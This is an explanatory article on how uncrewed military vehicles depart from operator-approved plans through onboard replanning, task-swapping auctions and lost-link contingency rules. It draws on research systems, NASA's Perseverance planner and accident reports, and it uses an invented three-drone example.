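# How Uncrewed Military Vehicles Depart from Approved Plans

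## What does an operator approve, and why might the mission differ?

Uncrewed military vehicles are aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines that carry no crew. An operator tasks and supervises them from a ground station, a ship or a crewed aircraft. Operators supervising several vehicles seldom steer any of them. Software works out a plan and displays a plan preview, which shows where each vehicle will go, what it will do there and when. If satisfied, the operator approves the plan by releasing it for execution.

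The mission can then differ from the preview the operator saw. A vehicle may take another route, trade tasks with a neighbouring vehicle or fall back on an instruction written before launch. Any such difference is a departure, whether or not it breaks a rule. Many departures are too small to matter, but others would have made the operator hesitate to approve the plan if the preview had shown them.

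### Tasking by goals and plays

*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) noted that the uncrewed aircraft then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers each, all fully occupied and many using a joystick. The paper came out of a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed to have one person control five or more armed aircraft in a realistic simulation. One person cannot fly five aircraft by joystick at once, so the operator had to give a different kind of order.

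Miller and colleagues borrowed their answer from team sports. In American football, the quarterback calls a play, a short name for a pattern the whole team has learned, and each player carries out his part with some freedom. In the software version, a play is a named task made up of smaller tasks. "Ground Attack", for instance, always includes flying to the target, attacking it and flying out. It may also include an attack on the enemy's air defences, for which the software has three methods to choose from.

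The operator decides how far down this tree to specify the plan. An operator with little time can name the play, fill in a few essentials and leave the rest to a planning program. For an attack on an airfield, the essentials were the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. An operator who has more time, or trusts the program less, can pick the methods and require or forbid particular tasks and aircraft. The program must then build a plan that meets all the operator's requirements, or report that it cannot. The designers also left some choices, such as the target, to people even where the program could have made them.

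An operator who calls a play authorises any variation that fits under its name. If a pilot orders an uncrewed wingman to "reconnoiter" an area, the wingman may take whatever path and speed its software selects. Miller and colleagues describe this as a trade in which the operator gives the order faster but has less say over the details.

Later systems also used plays. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005) reports an experiment in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They used plays, waypoints (points on a map that a robot must pass through) or both, and the flexible interface improved performance. The control station described in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017) lets one operator direct a mixed group of vehicles through plays, while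 software assigns the vehicles' tasks and plans their routes.

Operators supply limits as well as goals. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) lists what people must provide even to highly autonomous vehicles, including high-level objectives, operational constraints, rules of engagement (the conditions under which a force may use its weapons) and the authorisation of weapons. Conditions of this kind are the approved limits. They apply to every route, so they stay the same when the route changes.

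The committee also reproduced a scale from the team behind the X-45, an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, with two terms that are still in use. Under management by consent, the system recommends an action and waits for the operator to agree. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. The committee pointed out that each activity within a mission may have its own degree of autonomy, so a single mission can mix the two. An operator might require consent for every strike but let vehicles choose their own way around a storm.

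### The plan preview as a backbrief

The screen that Miller and colleagues built shows roughly what a preview contains. Its upper half held the tree of tasks chosen so far. The lower half showed the available aircraft, the aircraft already assigned and a terrain map. A button opened a timeline of each aircraft's activities. The operator could accept the plan or change it.

An accepted plan passed through a separate component before reaching the aircraft's controls, and that component adjusted the plan from moment to moment during the mission. The designers expected the mission to differ in its details from the plan on the screen, because a plan complete in every detail would be out of date long before take-off. It would have to include items such as a wing-flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a given hundredth of a second. They observed that the only practical example of a fully specified plan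 is the record of a mission that is already over. A preview therefore shows one way of carrying out the order, at a level of detail that a person can take in.

Soldiers have long used a similar exchange, the backbrief, in which a subordinate restates an order to the commander before acting on it. U.S. Army units have used it at two points. Right after receiving the order, subordinates repeat what the commander wants them to do and why. After making their own plans, they explain how they will do it. In *8-23 Brief Purpose*, training material from Marine Corps University, a commander says a similar briefing helps him find gaps in the plan, notice where his subordinates' plans do not match his own, and learn how they intend to accomplish the mission.

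A preview serves the operator in much the same way. The operator states a goal, the software returns a plan, and the operator checks it for mistakes before anything moves. But a preview is more like the later briefing than the earlier one. A lieutenant who can repeat the reason for an order has shown some grasp of it, whereas a map with three coloured routes shows only the method. The operator has to trust that the method will still serve the purpose if something changes.

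### Commander's intent and the duty to depart from an order

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on command, sets out an approach called mission command, in which commanders state the result they want and leave subordinates to decide how to reach it. The central element is the commander's intent, a brief statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at its end. This statement lets subordinates act without further orders when events do not follow the plan.

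Under this approach, soldiers follow their orders until they see that the orders no longer suit the situation. They then do what best serves the commander's intent and report when they can. If there is time, they should describe the new situation and recommend a course of action before acting. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they "must depart from their orders". They should weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. The commander remains responsible for the result, because the Army allows commanders to delegate authority but not responsibility.

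In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck tested how well commanders communicate intent to their subordinates in four U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion commander issued an order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week on their own plans and briefed them back. Afterward, they received unexpected reports from an imagined battlefield. In one, a company could no longer carry out its task but could still help achieve the battalion's larger aim. In another, it had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders had already described the responses they would expect.

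The company commanders' responses matched their battalion commander's intent in 17 of 32 cases. Shattuck thought that figure generous. Three of the matches were coincidences that arose from misread information, and in three more the battalion commander had accepted a substantially different decision because it was along the right lines. Excluding those six leaves 11 of 32, or 34%. Some of the officers who missed the intent stuck to their original task after events had overtaken it. All of the officers had briefed their plans to the person who gave the order, yet on the stricter count most did not do what that person wanted once the plan no longer fit. The sample was small and the exercise took place in garrison, so the percentages may not carry over to combat.

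Part of the trouble may be how commanders write their intent. In *Commander's Intent Redux*, a 2025 article in the Canadian Army Journal, Rolls cites the psychologist Gary Klein's analysis of 35 intent statements from units in training, of which only 19% gave the purpose of the mission. Rolls considers purpose the most important part because it usually remains valid when the method has failed. He would abolish the separate intent paragraph and put a clear purpose in the mission statement so that readers don't miss it.

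Some researchers want to extend mission command to machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a fictional story. The commander of a unit under fire decides to send a badly wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly covered one, puts concealment ahead of speed and asks to be notified, with a recommendation, of any deviation that adds more than 5% to the expected travel time. The vehicle gives a backbrief covering the mission, the route and the main constraints.

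In a scenario written by Hepworth and colleagues, a fallen tree blocks the vehicle's track, and the detour will add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working properly, much as it would between two soldiers. But they chose the commander's response, and a commander who knew of an ambush on the detour would have read the message differently.

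They also qualify the comparison. In their view, mutual trust does not apply to machines, although a commander can have confidence in one, and commander's intent and initiative apply only in part, depending on the context. A drone has a goal and a set of approved limits, but it lacks a lieutenant's years of training and shared sense of what the unit is for. The limits rule out some actions but still allow many that the operator would never have chosen.

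### Why a plan goes stale in a contested environment

Every plan depends on assumptions about where the threats are, which routes are open and whether messages will get through. In a contested environment, an enemy tries to make those assumptions false by jamming, deceiving or attacking the vehicles. Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century chief of the Prussian general staff, held that no plan is at all certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The U.S. Army's manual gives more ordinary examples, such as the enemy behaving unexpectedly, a route becoming impassable, or a unit using up its supplies faster than predicted.

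A typical surprise for uncrewed vehicles is a "pop-up" threat, such as a radar that was silent during planning and starts transmitting while the vehicles are on their way. The National Research Council committee listed the positions of such threats among the information that cooperating vehicles share. In 2005, vehicles still relied heavily on people to change the plan after a surprise. Onboard replanning, in which the vehicles compute a new plan or repair the old one themselves, was uncommon.

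Operators can step in only while the radio link works. Hepworth and colleagues point out that a vehicle that needs a constant, high-capacity link is vulnerable to interference, and an enemy has every reason to interfere. The same enemy can make the plan wrong and, perhaps within minutes, cut off the person who would have corrected it. The Air Force Reserve Command, in an account of a test flight, describes aircraft that can operate semi-autonomously in high-risk areas while operators keep "strategic and ethical oversight". That is a reasonable aim, but it is unclear what oversight means when the operator can neither see the aircraft nor communicate with them.

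### Three drones

A small invented case makes the problem concrete. An operator has three drones and wants two areas searched and a crossing watched. Only Drone 3 is armed. The software proposes that Drone 1 search Area A, Drone 2 search Area B and Drone 3 watch Crossing C. The preview shows the routes on a map and the times on a timeline. The operator approves the plan, with these approved limits:

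- No drone may enter Zone Z, which lies over a town.
- Every drone must land with at least 20% of its battery left.
- No drone may strike without the operator's consent.

At minute 12 the enemy jams the link to the operator. The drones can still communicate with one another, and the rules for a lost link allow them to continue. At minute 15, before Drones 2 and 3 reach their tasks, a radar appears on Drone 2's route to Area B. The drones' software compares the alternatives and calculates that the group will do better if Drones 2 and 3 swap tasks.

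| Drone | Approved task | Task after minute 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | Search Area A | Search Area A |
| Drone 2 | Search Area B | Watch Crossing C |
| Drone 3 (armed) | Watch Crossing C | Search Area B |

The swap seems sensible because both areas get searched, the crossing gets watched, and Drone 2 stays away from the radar. The drones also keep within every approved limit. They remain outside Zone Z, they will land with enough battery, and nobody has fired a weapon. But an armed drone is now circling over Area B, where the operator had agreed to send an unarmed one. The preview never showed this, and the operator doesn't know about it because the link is down. Is this still the mission the operator approved?

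## How do vehicles replan after approval?

The swap that puts an armed drone over Area B is one of five kinds of change that vehicles can make to an approved plan. The table lists them from the smallest, in which a vehicle does what the operator approved but at a different time, to the largest, in which the goal changes.

| Change | Typical trigger | What the software computes | What stays fixed |
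|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting times | A task runs long or ends early | New start times | Tasks, routes and who does what |
| Rerouting | An obstacle or threat on the route | A new path, scored for time, energy and risk | The task and who does it |
| Swapping tasks | One vehicle's task becomes harder for it | A new match of vehicles to tasks | The list of tasks |
| Dropping or adding tasks | Too little energy or time, or some to spare | Which tasks fit, by priority | The goal |
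| Changing the goal | New orders, or a target that proves hostile | A new list of tasks | The approved limits |

The approved limits should hold through all five kinds of change. Large changes usually lead to smaller ones. For example, two drones that trade tasks also need new routes and times.

### Shifting times: the planner on Perseverance

NASA's Perseverance rover has used onboard software to rearrange its daily activities on Mars since October 2023. Before then, operators sent it commands with fixed times and allotted extra time to each activity to be safe. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a study of the older rover Curiosity, which operators commanded the same way. Curiosity's activities took 28% less time than allotted on average, and much of the spare time and energy was wasted.

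Operators now send a plan file of up to 100 activities. Each activity has a priority and a time window in which it may run, but no exact start time. Operators can make one activity depend on another, for example by having the rover photograph its surroundings only after a drive has ended. They can also set a minimum battery charge.

A scheduling program on the rover chooses a time for each activity, in order of priority. It starts with the activity's permitted window, removes the times that the battery, the power supply or another activity rules out, and places the activity in a remaining slot. It does not look ahead to later activities or go back to change earlier ones. Computer scientists call this a greedy method.

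A greedy scheduler can miss a plan that a person would spot. Suppose a one-hour photograph may run at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, a less important one-hour measurement must run between 10:00 and 11:00, and the rover cannot do both at once. If the scheduler puts the photograph at 10:00, it has to leave out the measurement, although starting the photograph at 11:00 would have made room for both. JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, accepted this weakness because the method is quick. The rover's processor runs at 133 MHz, and the planner shares it with about 90 other software tasks. To save more time, the scheduler works on only part of the activity list and adds more activities as the rover completes earlier ones.

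A separate program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and checks it about once a second. If the rover is idle and a later activity is ready, the controller starts that activity early. If a motor is colder than predicted and needs more heating, the controller delays the activity that uses it. If an activity is delayed too long, it loses its time slot and the scheduler has to find it a new one.

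Bigger surprises set off a full rescheduling. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, lists the triggers:

- The rover activates a new plan or wakes from sleep.
- An activity fails, or the software aborts it or refuses to start it.
- An activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set margin.
- A timer runs out, which happens hourly while the rover is awake.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that rescheduling took six seconds on average in the first year but can take tens of seconds. The rover keeps working while it reschedules, so a new schedule could set an activity to start at a time that has already passed. The engineers solved this with a commit window, a short period just ahead in which the scheduler may not place any new start. Activities already due to start in that period are committed, and the plan controller handles them. The team also built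 a model to vary the window's length, but flew a fixed window because the gain did not justify the extra software and testing.

Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans over 656 Martian days and run 10,688 scheduling cycles. That is about 16 cycles a day, so the operators approve a plan knowing that the rover will recompute it many times. Gaines counts five anomalies in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software, and the rover lost an activity in two of them. The planner cannot move the rover's communication windows, and the older protections against human command errors still apply to the commands it sends to the hardware.

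Perseverance's record is good evidence that operators can work with a plan whose times keep changing. It is much weaker evidence about contested environments, because the rover's surprises come from cold motors, long drives and a battery that holds more or less charge than expected, not from an enemy trying to make the planner choose badly. Perseverance also works alone, so its record provides no evidence about swaps between vehicles.

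### Rerouting around hazards and threats

Perseverance also chooses much of its own path. According to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), it has covered about 75% of its driving distance in a mode that steers around hazards its cameras detect and keep-out zones that people on Earth marked in advance. It drove about another 23% by following the path sent from Earth. In a third, rarely used mode, the rover makes the same terrain checks as in the first, but operators allow it only to stop at an obstacle, not to steer around it.

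The route a vehicle drives can differ from the one planned. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* includes a map of a drive on 10 December 2025, for which an AI model had chosen the waypoints. The map shows the planned route in magenta and the actual route in orange.

A military vehicle has more to weigh than rocks. Woodrow, Purry and colleagues, in *Autonomous AUV Mission Planning and Replanning*, describe software that a British company was developing in about 2006 for the Ministry of Defence's future uncrewed submarines. It scores each possible path by adding up four costs:

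cost = a × energy + b × time + c × physical risk + d × risk of detection

The user chooses the weights a, b, c and d before the mission. Woodrow and colleagues call the result the vehicle's "personality". The software then looks for the lowest-cost path that avoids the exclusion zones. In one of their examples, weights that favour saving energy send the submarine across shallow water, while more cautious weights send it around.

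The same sum shows how Drone 2 might respond to the radar on its way to Area B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct route takes 10 minutes with a 0.4 chance of detection, and a detour takes 14 minutes with a 0.05 chance. Each minute adds 1 point, and we ignore energy and physical risk. If detection has a weight of 20, the direct route totals 10 + 8 = 18 points and the detour 14 + 1 = 15, so the drone takes the detour. If detection has a weight of 5, the direct route totals 12 and the detour 14.25, so the drone flies past the radar. An operator who saw only a coloured line on the preview would not know which weight the drone was using.

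### Swapping tasks by auction

A group of vehicles can also respond to the radar by dividing the work differently. They need a way to do this without relying on one central computer, which an enemy could destroy or cut off. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) proposed the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which researchers still use as a standard of comparison. In CBBA, the vehicles bid on tasks and agree among themselves who wins each one, without a central auctioneer.

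The algorithm alternates between bidding and exchanging messages. Each vehicle builds an ordered list of tasks, its bundle. Its bid for a task is the amount by which adding that task would raise the score of its own plan:

bid = score of the plan with the task − score of the plan without it

Each vehicle then sends its neighbours the highest bid it has on record for each task, with the name of the bidder. The highest bidder wins. A vehicle that loses a task also gives up every task it added to its bundle afterwards, because it calculated those bids assuming it would do the lost one. It then bids again, and the process repeats until nothing changes. The vehicles don't need to share their positions or routes, only their bids.

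Here are invented bids for the three drones just after the radar appears. To keep the example small, each drone may hold only one task.

| Drone | Search Area A | Search Area B | Watch Crossing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 90 | 40 | 30 |
| Drone 2 | 50 | 35 (85 before the radar) | 70 |
| Drone 3 (armed) | 30 | 60 | 65 |

Before the radar, Drone 2 won Area B with a bid of 85, and the operator approved the plan that the auction produced. Now the drones clear the old bids and bid again. Suppose Drones 2 and 3 are out of range of each other but can both reach Drone 1.

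1. Drone 1 claims Area A with 90. Drone 2 claims Crossing C with 70, and Drone 3 claims it too, with 65.
2. Drones 2 and 3 send their claims to Drone 1, which records 70 as the highest bid for the crossing and passes this on to Drone 3.
3. Drone 3 gives up the crossing. Its bid of 30 cannot beat 90 for Area A, but nobody has claimed Area B, so it claims Area B with 60.
4. The next round of messages turns up no conflict, and the auction ends.

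The new plan scores 90 + 70 + 60 = 220. Keeping the approved tasks would have scored 90 + 35 + 65 = 190, so the swap is better on these numbers.

However, the auction does not always find the best plan. Choi and colleagues prove only a limit on how bad the result can be. If Drone 3 had bid 75 for the crossing instead of 65, it would have kept it, and Drone 2 would have gone back to Area B, past the radar. That plan would have scored 200, while the swap would still have scored 220. A small change in one drone's estimate can therefore decide whether the armed drone ends up over Area B.

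The table doesn't reflect that Drone 3 carries a weapon. The designers could have subtracted points for sending an armed drone where an unarmed one would do. Without that penalty, the drones will trade tasks as though all three were alike.

### When jamming splits the group

Choi and colleagues prove that CBBA settles on an assignment in which no two vehicles hold the same task. The proof requires designers to score tasks so that a task never becomes more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has taken on others. The vehicles can reach agreement even if they have different information about the battlefield, but they must be able to communicate. Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *CC-OPI* that the network may change and individual links may drop, as long as the links that appear over some limited period together connect the whole group.

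Suppose the enemy also jams the links between the drones, so that Drones 1 and 2 can still exchange messages but Drone 3 is cut off. Drone 2 bids 70 for the crossing and receives no other bid. Drone 3 has not heard about the radar, so it continues to the crossing as the operator approved. Two drones now watch the crossing and none searches Area B, even though each part of the group has an internally consistent plan.

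Reconnection also causes problems. Liu and Zhang point out that the usual auction rules compare only the current bids and ignore the distance a vehicle has already flown. A drone that has nearly reached its task can lose it to a slightly higher bid, turn around, and arrive too late for any other task. If the links keep breaking and returning, the assignment can switch back and forth between vehicles.

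Their own algorithm makes three main changes. It adds a penalty for tasks outside a vehicle's home area, so separated vehicles are less likely to chase the same distant task. It locks a vehicle's current action, so a new bid cannot interrupt the final approach. It also moves urgent tasks that no vehicle has taken into an emergency pool, where the distance penalty no longer applies. In simulated disaster relief, with radios that reached 250 metres, the vehicles completed about 80% of their tasks. That was about seven percentage points more than with CBBA's rules adapted for use during flight, and about 20 more than with methods that settle the whole plan before any vehicle moves. But the vehicles also sent more messages and made some wasted trips.

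Individual messages can also be lost. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) had four simulated robots divide ten targets before setting off. They counted an allocation as stable only if it assigned every target once and then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. A version of CBBA that does not need the robots to act in step reached a stable allocation in 98 of 100 trials with perfect links, but in 9 of 100 when the simulation dropped half of all messages.

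Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials even then. In one, each robot solves the whole assignment problem itself. The robots all start from the same list of targets and positions, so they get the same answer without negotiating. This is an attractive way to resist jamming, but it relies on the robots having identical information. If only Drone 2 detects the radar and cannot report it, the drones will be solving different problems, and their answers may be incompatible.

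### The two layers of OPS-USERS

If vehicles can trade tasks in seconds, an operator who has to approve every trade will slow them down. OPS-USERS, a research system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built with U.S. Navy funding, handles this by dividing decisions into two layers. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes how one operator uses the system to direct a mixed team of aircraft and boats that search for targets, track them and attack the hostile ones.

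The operator controls the upper layer, the list of tasks. Software at the ground station works out whether the team can carry out a list, and the operator can add tasks and see which ones no longer fit. The vehicles receive a list only after the operator approves it, even if the system created some of the tasks itself. For example, when a vehicle stops tracking a target, the software writes a new task to check on that target later, and the task waits for the next approval.

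The vehicles control the lower layer. Each carries a processor running CBBA, and together they settle which vehicle does each task and when. In the version that Cummings and colleagues tested, planning for four vehicles and ten tasks took less than a second. The vehicles also schedule their own refuelling. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, say that the vehicles can switch tasks without human intervention because repairing the plan among themselves is faster than waiting for the operator's next update. They can also carry on if the link to the operator fails.

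Weapons are an exception to this freedom. Only an armed aircraft can take on an attack, and the operator must confirm that the target is hostile and approve the weapon's release.

Under this arrangement, the operator of the three drones would have approved a list of tasks: search Area A, search Area B, and watch Crossing C. The swap does not change that list, so it needs no new approval, but it is still a departure if the preview showed Drone 3 at the crossing. An operator who wanted the armed drone to stay there would have trouble specifying that, because operators in this kind of system assign tasks to the team rather than to particular vehicles.

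The division works best when it makes little difference which vehicle does a task. Two unarmed drones with similar cameras can swap tasks without the operator caring much. The argument for it is weaker when the vehicles differ in what they carry, what they cost, or how people on the ground will react to seeing them.

### Dropping tasks, adding tasks and changing the goal

Perseverance can drop an activity when time or energy runs short. Whether other activities are dropped too depends on the conditions that the operators wrote. If activity D may run only after activity C has finished, dropping C also drops D. Operators can instead let D run if C has either finished or is not scheduled. JPL's engineers tested both forms before relying on them.

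The rover can also add activities, but only ones that operators have already approved and marked as optional. It carries them out if it has the resources, usually because earlier activities used less energy than expected. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of the optional activities ran successfully.

The British submarine software dropped whole goals. In one simulated mission, it accepted four of five goals and rejected the fifth because that goal had a lower priority and needed more energy than the submarine had. The software first picks and orders goals using rough estimates of the resources they need. It then plans each task in detail and changes the order if the detailed estimates differ from the rough ones.

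Dropping a goal can change what a mission accomplishes more than any swap can. If the fifth goal had been to check a channel for mines before a ship came through, a plan that completed four of the five goals would seem mostly successful but could leave the ship in danger. Whether the software keeps that goal depends on the user having given it a high enough priority, and on that priority still being right when energy runs low.

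In all three systems, people changed the goals. Perseverance's operators write its list of activities. In the submarine system, the user could add, remove or alter goals, and the vehicle then replanned around them. In OPS-USERS, when the operator labels a target as hostile, the system creates a task to attack it, which changes the goal from watching to killing. The vehicles still cannot start that task without the operator's approval.

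The operator may also lose track of which goals are still in the plan. Woodrow and colleagues gave the operator's station its own copy of the planning software, but expected its plan to diverge from the submarine's as the submarine fell behind schedule or replanned. At each contact, the submarine would report its position, progress and battery level, and the station would estimate the current plan from those. The submarine could send the plan itself only over a fast link.

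### Repairing a plan or planning anew

When something goes wrong, software can repair the plan, changing as little as possible, or plan again from scratch. Repair is quicker and keeps more of the plan the operator saw. Planning from scratch can find improvements that a repair would miss, but it can also redirect vehicles that had no problem.

In the radar example, the smallest repair sends Drone 2 to Area B by a detour and leaves the other drones' plans unchanged, for a score of 190. A planner that starts over compares all six ways of giving three drones one task each and finds the swap, which scores 220. That is 30 points more, but it puts two drones where the operator did not expect them. Later work on measuring departures tries to quantify this drawback so that software can weigh it against the gain.

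Perseverance combines the two approaches. The plan controller makes small repairs to the timing, and the scheduler builds a new schedule only after a significant surprise. According to Gaines, the rover works this way so that it can respond without waiting for a full calculation and so that the processor has more time for other work. The commit window also protects whatever is about to start, and Liu and Zhang's lock similarly protects a drone on its final approach.

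A designer can also require a minimum gain before a plan changes. OPS-USERS alerts the operator to a new plan when it predicts the plan will perform at least 10% better than the current one. If the three drones applied that rule to their own swaps, this swap would go ahead, since 220 is about 16% more than 190. A 20% threshold would have kept the armed drone at the crossing. Neither threshold is obviously right, and the choice affects how often the operator's understanding of the mission becomes outdated.

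### What military tests have measured

The U.S. Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in 2025. Those flights do not show how several aircraft would divide their tasks after losing a link. The Air Force Reserve Command's account of semi-autonomous aircraft also describes an ability rather than a test result.

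Useful evidence about replanning would include the event that caused a change, the plan before and after it, and how often new plans broke an approved limit or left a task undone. Armed forces have good reason to keep such results secret, because an enemy who learned that a radar on one route makes two drones trade tasks could switch one on to draw the armed drone away from the crossing.

The published work on military replanning is older or comes from simulations. Woodrow and colleagues, who worked for the company developing the submarine software, wrote that programmes like theirs were leading to vehicles that are "truly autonomous". Their results came from a simulated submarine, and the trial on a real vehicle had not yet taken place.

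OPS-USERS got further, since Clare and colleagues report that its displays had controlled real small aircraft and ground vehicles. However, the performance figures come from simulated missions. In the missions that Cummings and colleagues ran, the enemy could not destroy any vehicles and the targets followed fixed paths. The planner also assumed that every vehicle was in working order and would carry out its tasks as expected, which is a strong assumption in war.

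The two 2026 studies of broken communication are also simulations, and neither is about combat. In Lott and Honary's study, messages were lost at random, in bursts, or because robots were too far apart. In Liu and Zhang's, vehicles lost contact mainly because they flew out of range while delivering supplies. In combat, an enemy can time its jamming to interrupt drones in the middle of an auction.

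## What do contingency rules do when the link is lost?

A contingency rule is simpler than onboard replanning because somebody chooses the response before launch, and the vehicle applies it when the event occurs. Uncrewed aircraft typically have such a rule for a lost link, and several expensive accidents began with a rule that the operators did not fully understand.

### The parts of a rule

A contingency rule, which engineers usually call a failsafe, consists of an event, a waiting time, an action, and a fallback in case the action can't work. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page in the drone maker DeltaQuad's manual, describes a typical one. If the link stays down for 60 seconds, the aircraft flies directly to its landing place at a preset altitude and lands. The user can choose a different action, such as circling in place, landing immediately, or ignoring the loss.

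The three drones that were searching two areas and watching a crossing might carry these two invented rules:

| Event | Waiting time | Action | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message from the operator | 60 seconds | Continue the approved tasks | Fly home by the stored route when the tasks are done |
| Battery only just enough to get home with 20% left | None | Fly home by the stored route | Land at once |

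The triggering event needs careful wording because a simple timer detects that messages have stopped, but not why. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, monitors a regular "heartbeat" message from the ground control station (GCS). ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists reasons the heartbeat might stop: the operator switched the station off, the aircraft flew out of range, a radio lost power, or a cable came loose. The autopilot treats all of these alike and would treat jamming the same way. The ground-vehicle version, described in ArduPilot's *Rover Failsafes*, waits five seconds by default and never triggers if no station has connected, whatever the user's settings.

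A link can also fail in only one direction. In 2016 the crew of an American MQ-1B Predator lost the usable signal from the aircraft, which made the flight data on their screens unreliable. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that the aircraft never began its lost-link procedure and kept responding to commands. Commands were still arriving, so the condition that triggers the procedure had presumably not been met. The crew's inputs then put the aircraft into a spin, and it was destroyed on impact.

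### From silence to landing

When the link is lost, an aircraft typically first holds its course or circles, so that a brief dropout does not end the mission. It may climb, which usually gives it a clearer radio path to the station. Meanwhile the crew works through a checklist and may try other equipment. If the link stays down, the aircraft flies a stored route, often to a point where a crew near the runway can reach it by direct radio, and then lands.

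FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, a 2016 notice from the US aviation regulator, calls for at least a route, places to circle, altitudes, communications procedures, and places to end the flight deliberately if recovery is not feasible. Details vary by aircraft and operation.

Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, simulated three lost-link rules already in use. Under the first, the aircraft turned back one minute after losing the link. Under the second, it turned back after eight minutes, having flown almost 15 nautical miles at the simulated cruising speed of 110 knots. Under the third, it kept to its programmed course but returned to its programmed altitude after one minute. Twelve retired air traffic controllers worked with each rule in a busy sector near Los Angeles, and the choice of rule made no significant difference to safety, efficiency or workload. This is mildly reassuring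 for civil airspace, but each controller handled only one uncrewed aircraft at a time, and the simulation did not include deliberate jamming.

Flight termination carries its own risk, because an aircraft can receive the command by mistake. In March 1999 staff at Nellis Air Force Base were testing a flight termination code, unaware that a Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance aircraft, was flying over a neighbouring range. The aircraft was high enough to receive the signal and responded as designed, according to *Innovative Development*, a RAND history of the programme. No one was in a position to disregard the command, and the crash cost an estimated $45 million.

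### Returning, continuing or attacking

Returning home when the link is lost is usually sensible in peacetime, because it protects the aircraft and the people beneath it. But if vehicles always return home in war, an enemy can stop any mission by jamming the link.

A vehicle can instead continue its mission when the link is lost. ArduPilot's software for ground vehicles can be set to ignore a lost link during an automatic mission, and the invented rule for the three drones does much the same. But a vehicle that continues may do much more than follow the approved route, as when Drones 2 and 3 traded tasks.

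The most consequential option is to attack a target that the operator selected before losing contact. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that flies like a drone and dives into its target. People largely piloted it until the final dive, but its guidance could pursue a selected target even if the link failed. If the link fails during the dive, the munition has only seconds left to fly, so what the operator knew about the target is probably still accurate.

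Continuing an attack after the link is lost is much harder to defend when the target was selected long before. In a Just Security scenario, a brigade launches a swarm at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The rule has to describe the target in terms that software can check. A position is useless once a tank has moved, while a description such as "any tank in this area" also covers tanks the operator never saw. Apart from any legal duty to stop and ask, whoever writes the rule must decide how old a target selection may be before the vehicle abandons the attack.

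### Why a rule can surprise the people who approved it

A preview of a plan often shows only the main route. Suppose each of three drones has ten points on its route, with a different response to a lost link at each point. The full plan then contains 30 branches plus the three main routes, not counting responses to low batteries or engine trouble. A display can show all the branches, but it becomes cluttered, and someone still has to check each one.

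Rules can also interact. When several trigger together in PX4, another open-source autopilot, the drone takes the most severe action. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* gives the example of a drone set to return home if it loses manual control and to land if it loses the ground station. If it loses both, it lands wherever it is. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, an aircraft can continue its lost-link action after the signal comes back, until the pilot changes the flight mode. A low battery may change the mode again in the meantime.

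Military aircraft have crashed when a contingency rule did not suit the situation in which the link was lost. In September 2020 an MQ-9A, the larger successor to the Predator, was rolling down a runway in Kuwait after landing when another crew used the same radio frequency to launch a different aircraft, and the MQ-9A lost its link. As Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* explains, the built-in procedure ran the engine towards full power to take off, and the aircraft left the runway. Taking off again may be reasonable for an aircraft that loses its link just above the runway, but this one was already on the ground and turning left out of control.

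The loss of a Global Hawk in North Dakota in August 2021 involved a longer chain, which Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* sets out:

1. A pilot's workstation locked up, and the aircraft headed home on its preprogrammed route.
2. The pilot should have cut the ground connection before the aircraft reached the start of its approach. The pilot did so too late, which set off the stored route for a missed landing.
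3. A second crew regained contact but sent an altitude command instead of a new route, leaving the aircraft about 4,000 feet too high.
4. The crew did not know that the missed-landing logic required a new route at that stage. The aircraft overshot the base and crashed in a field 6.8 miles north of the runway.

The investigators mainly blamed the second crew's commands. The crew might have given different commands if it had known which rule the aircraft was following.

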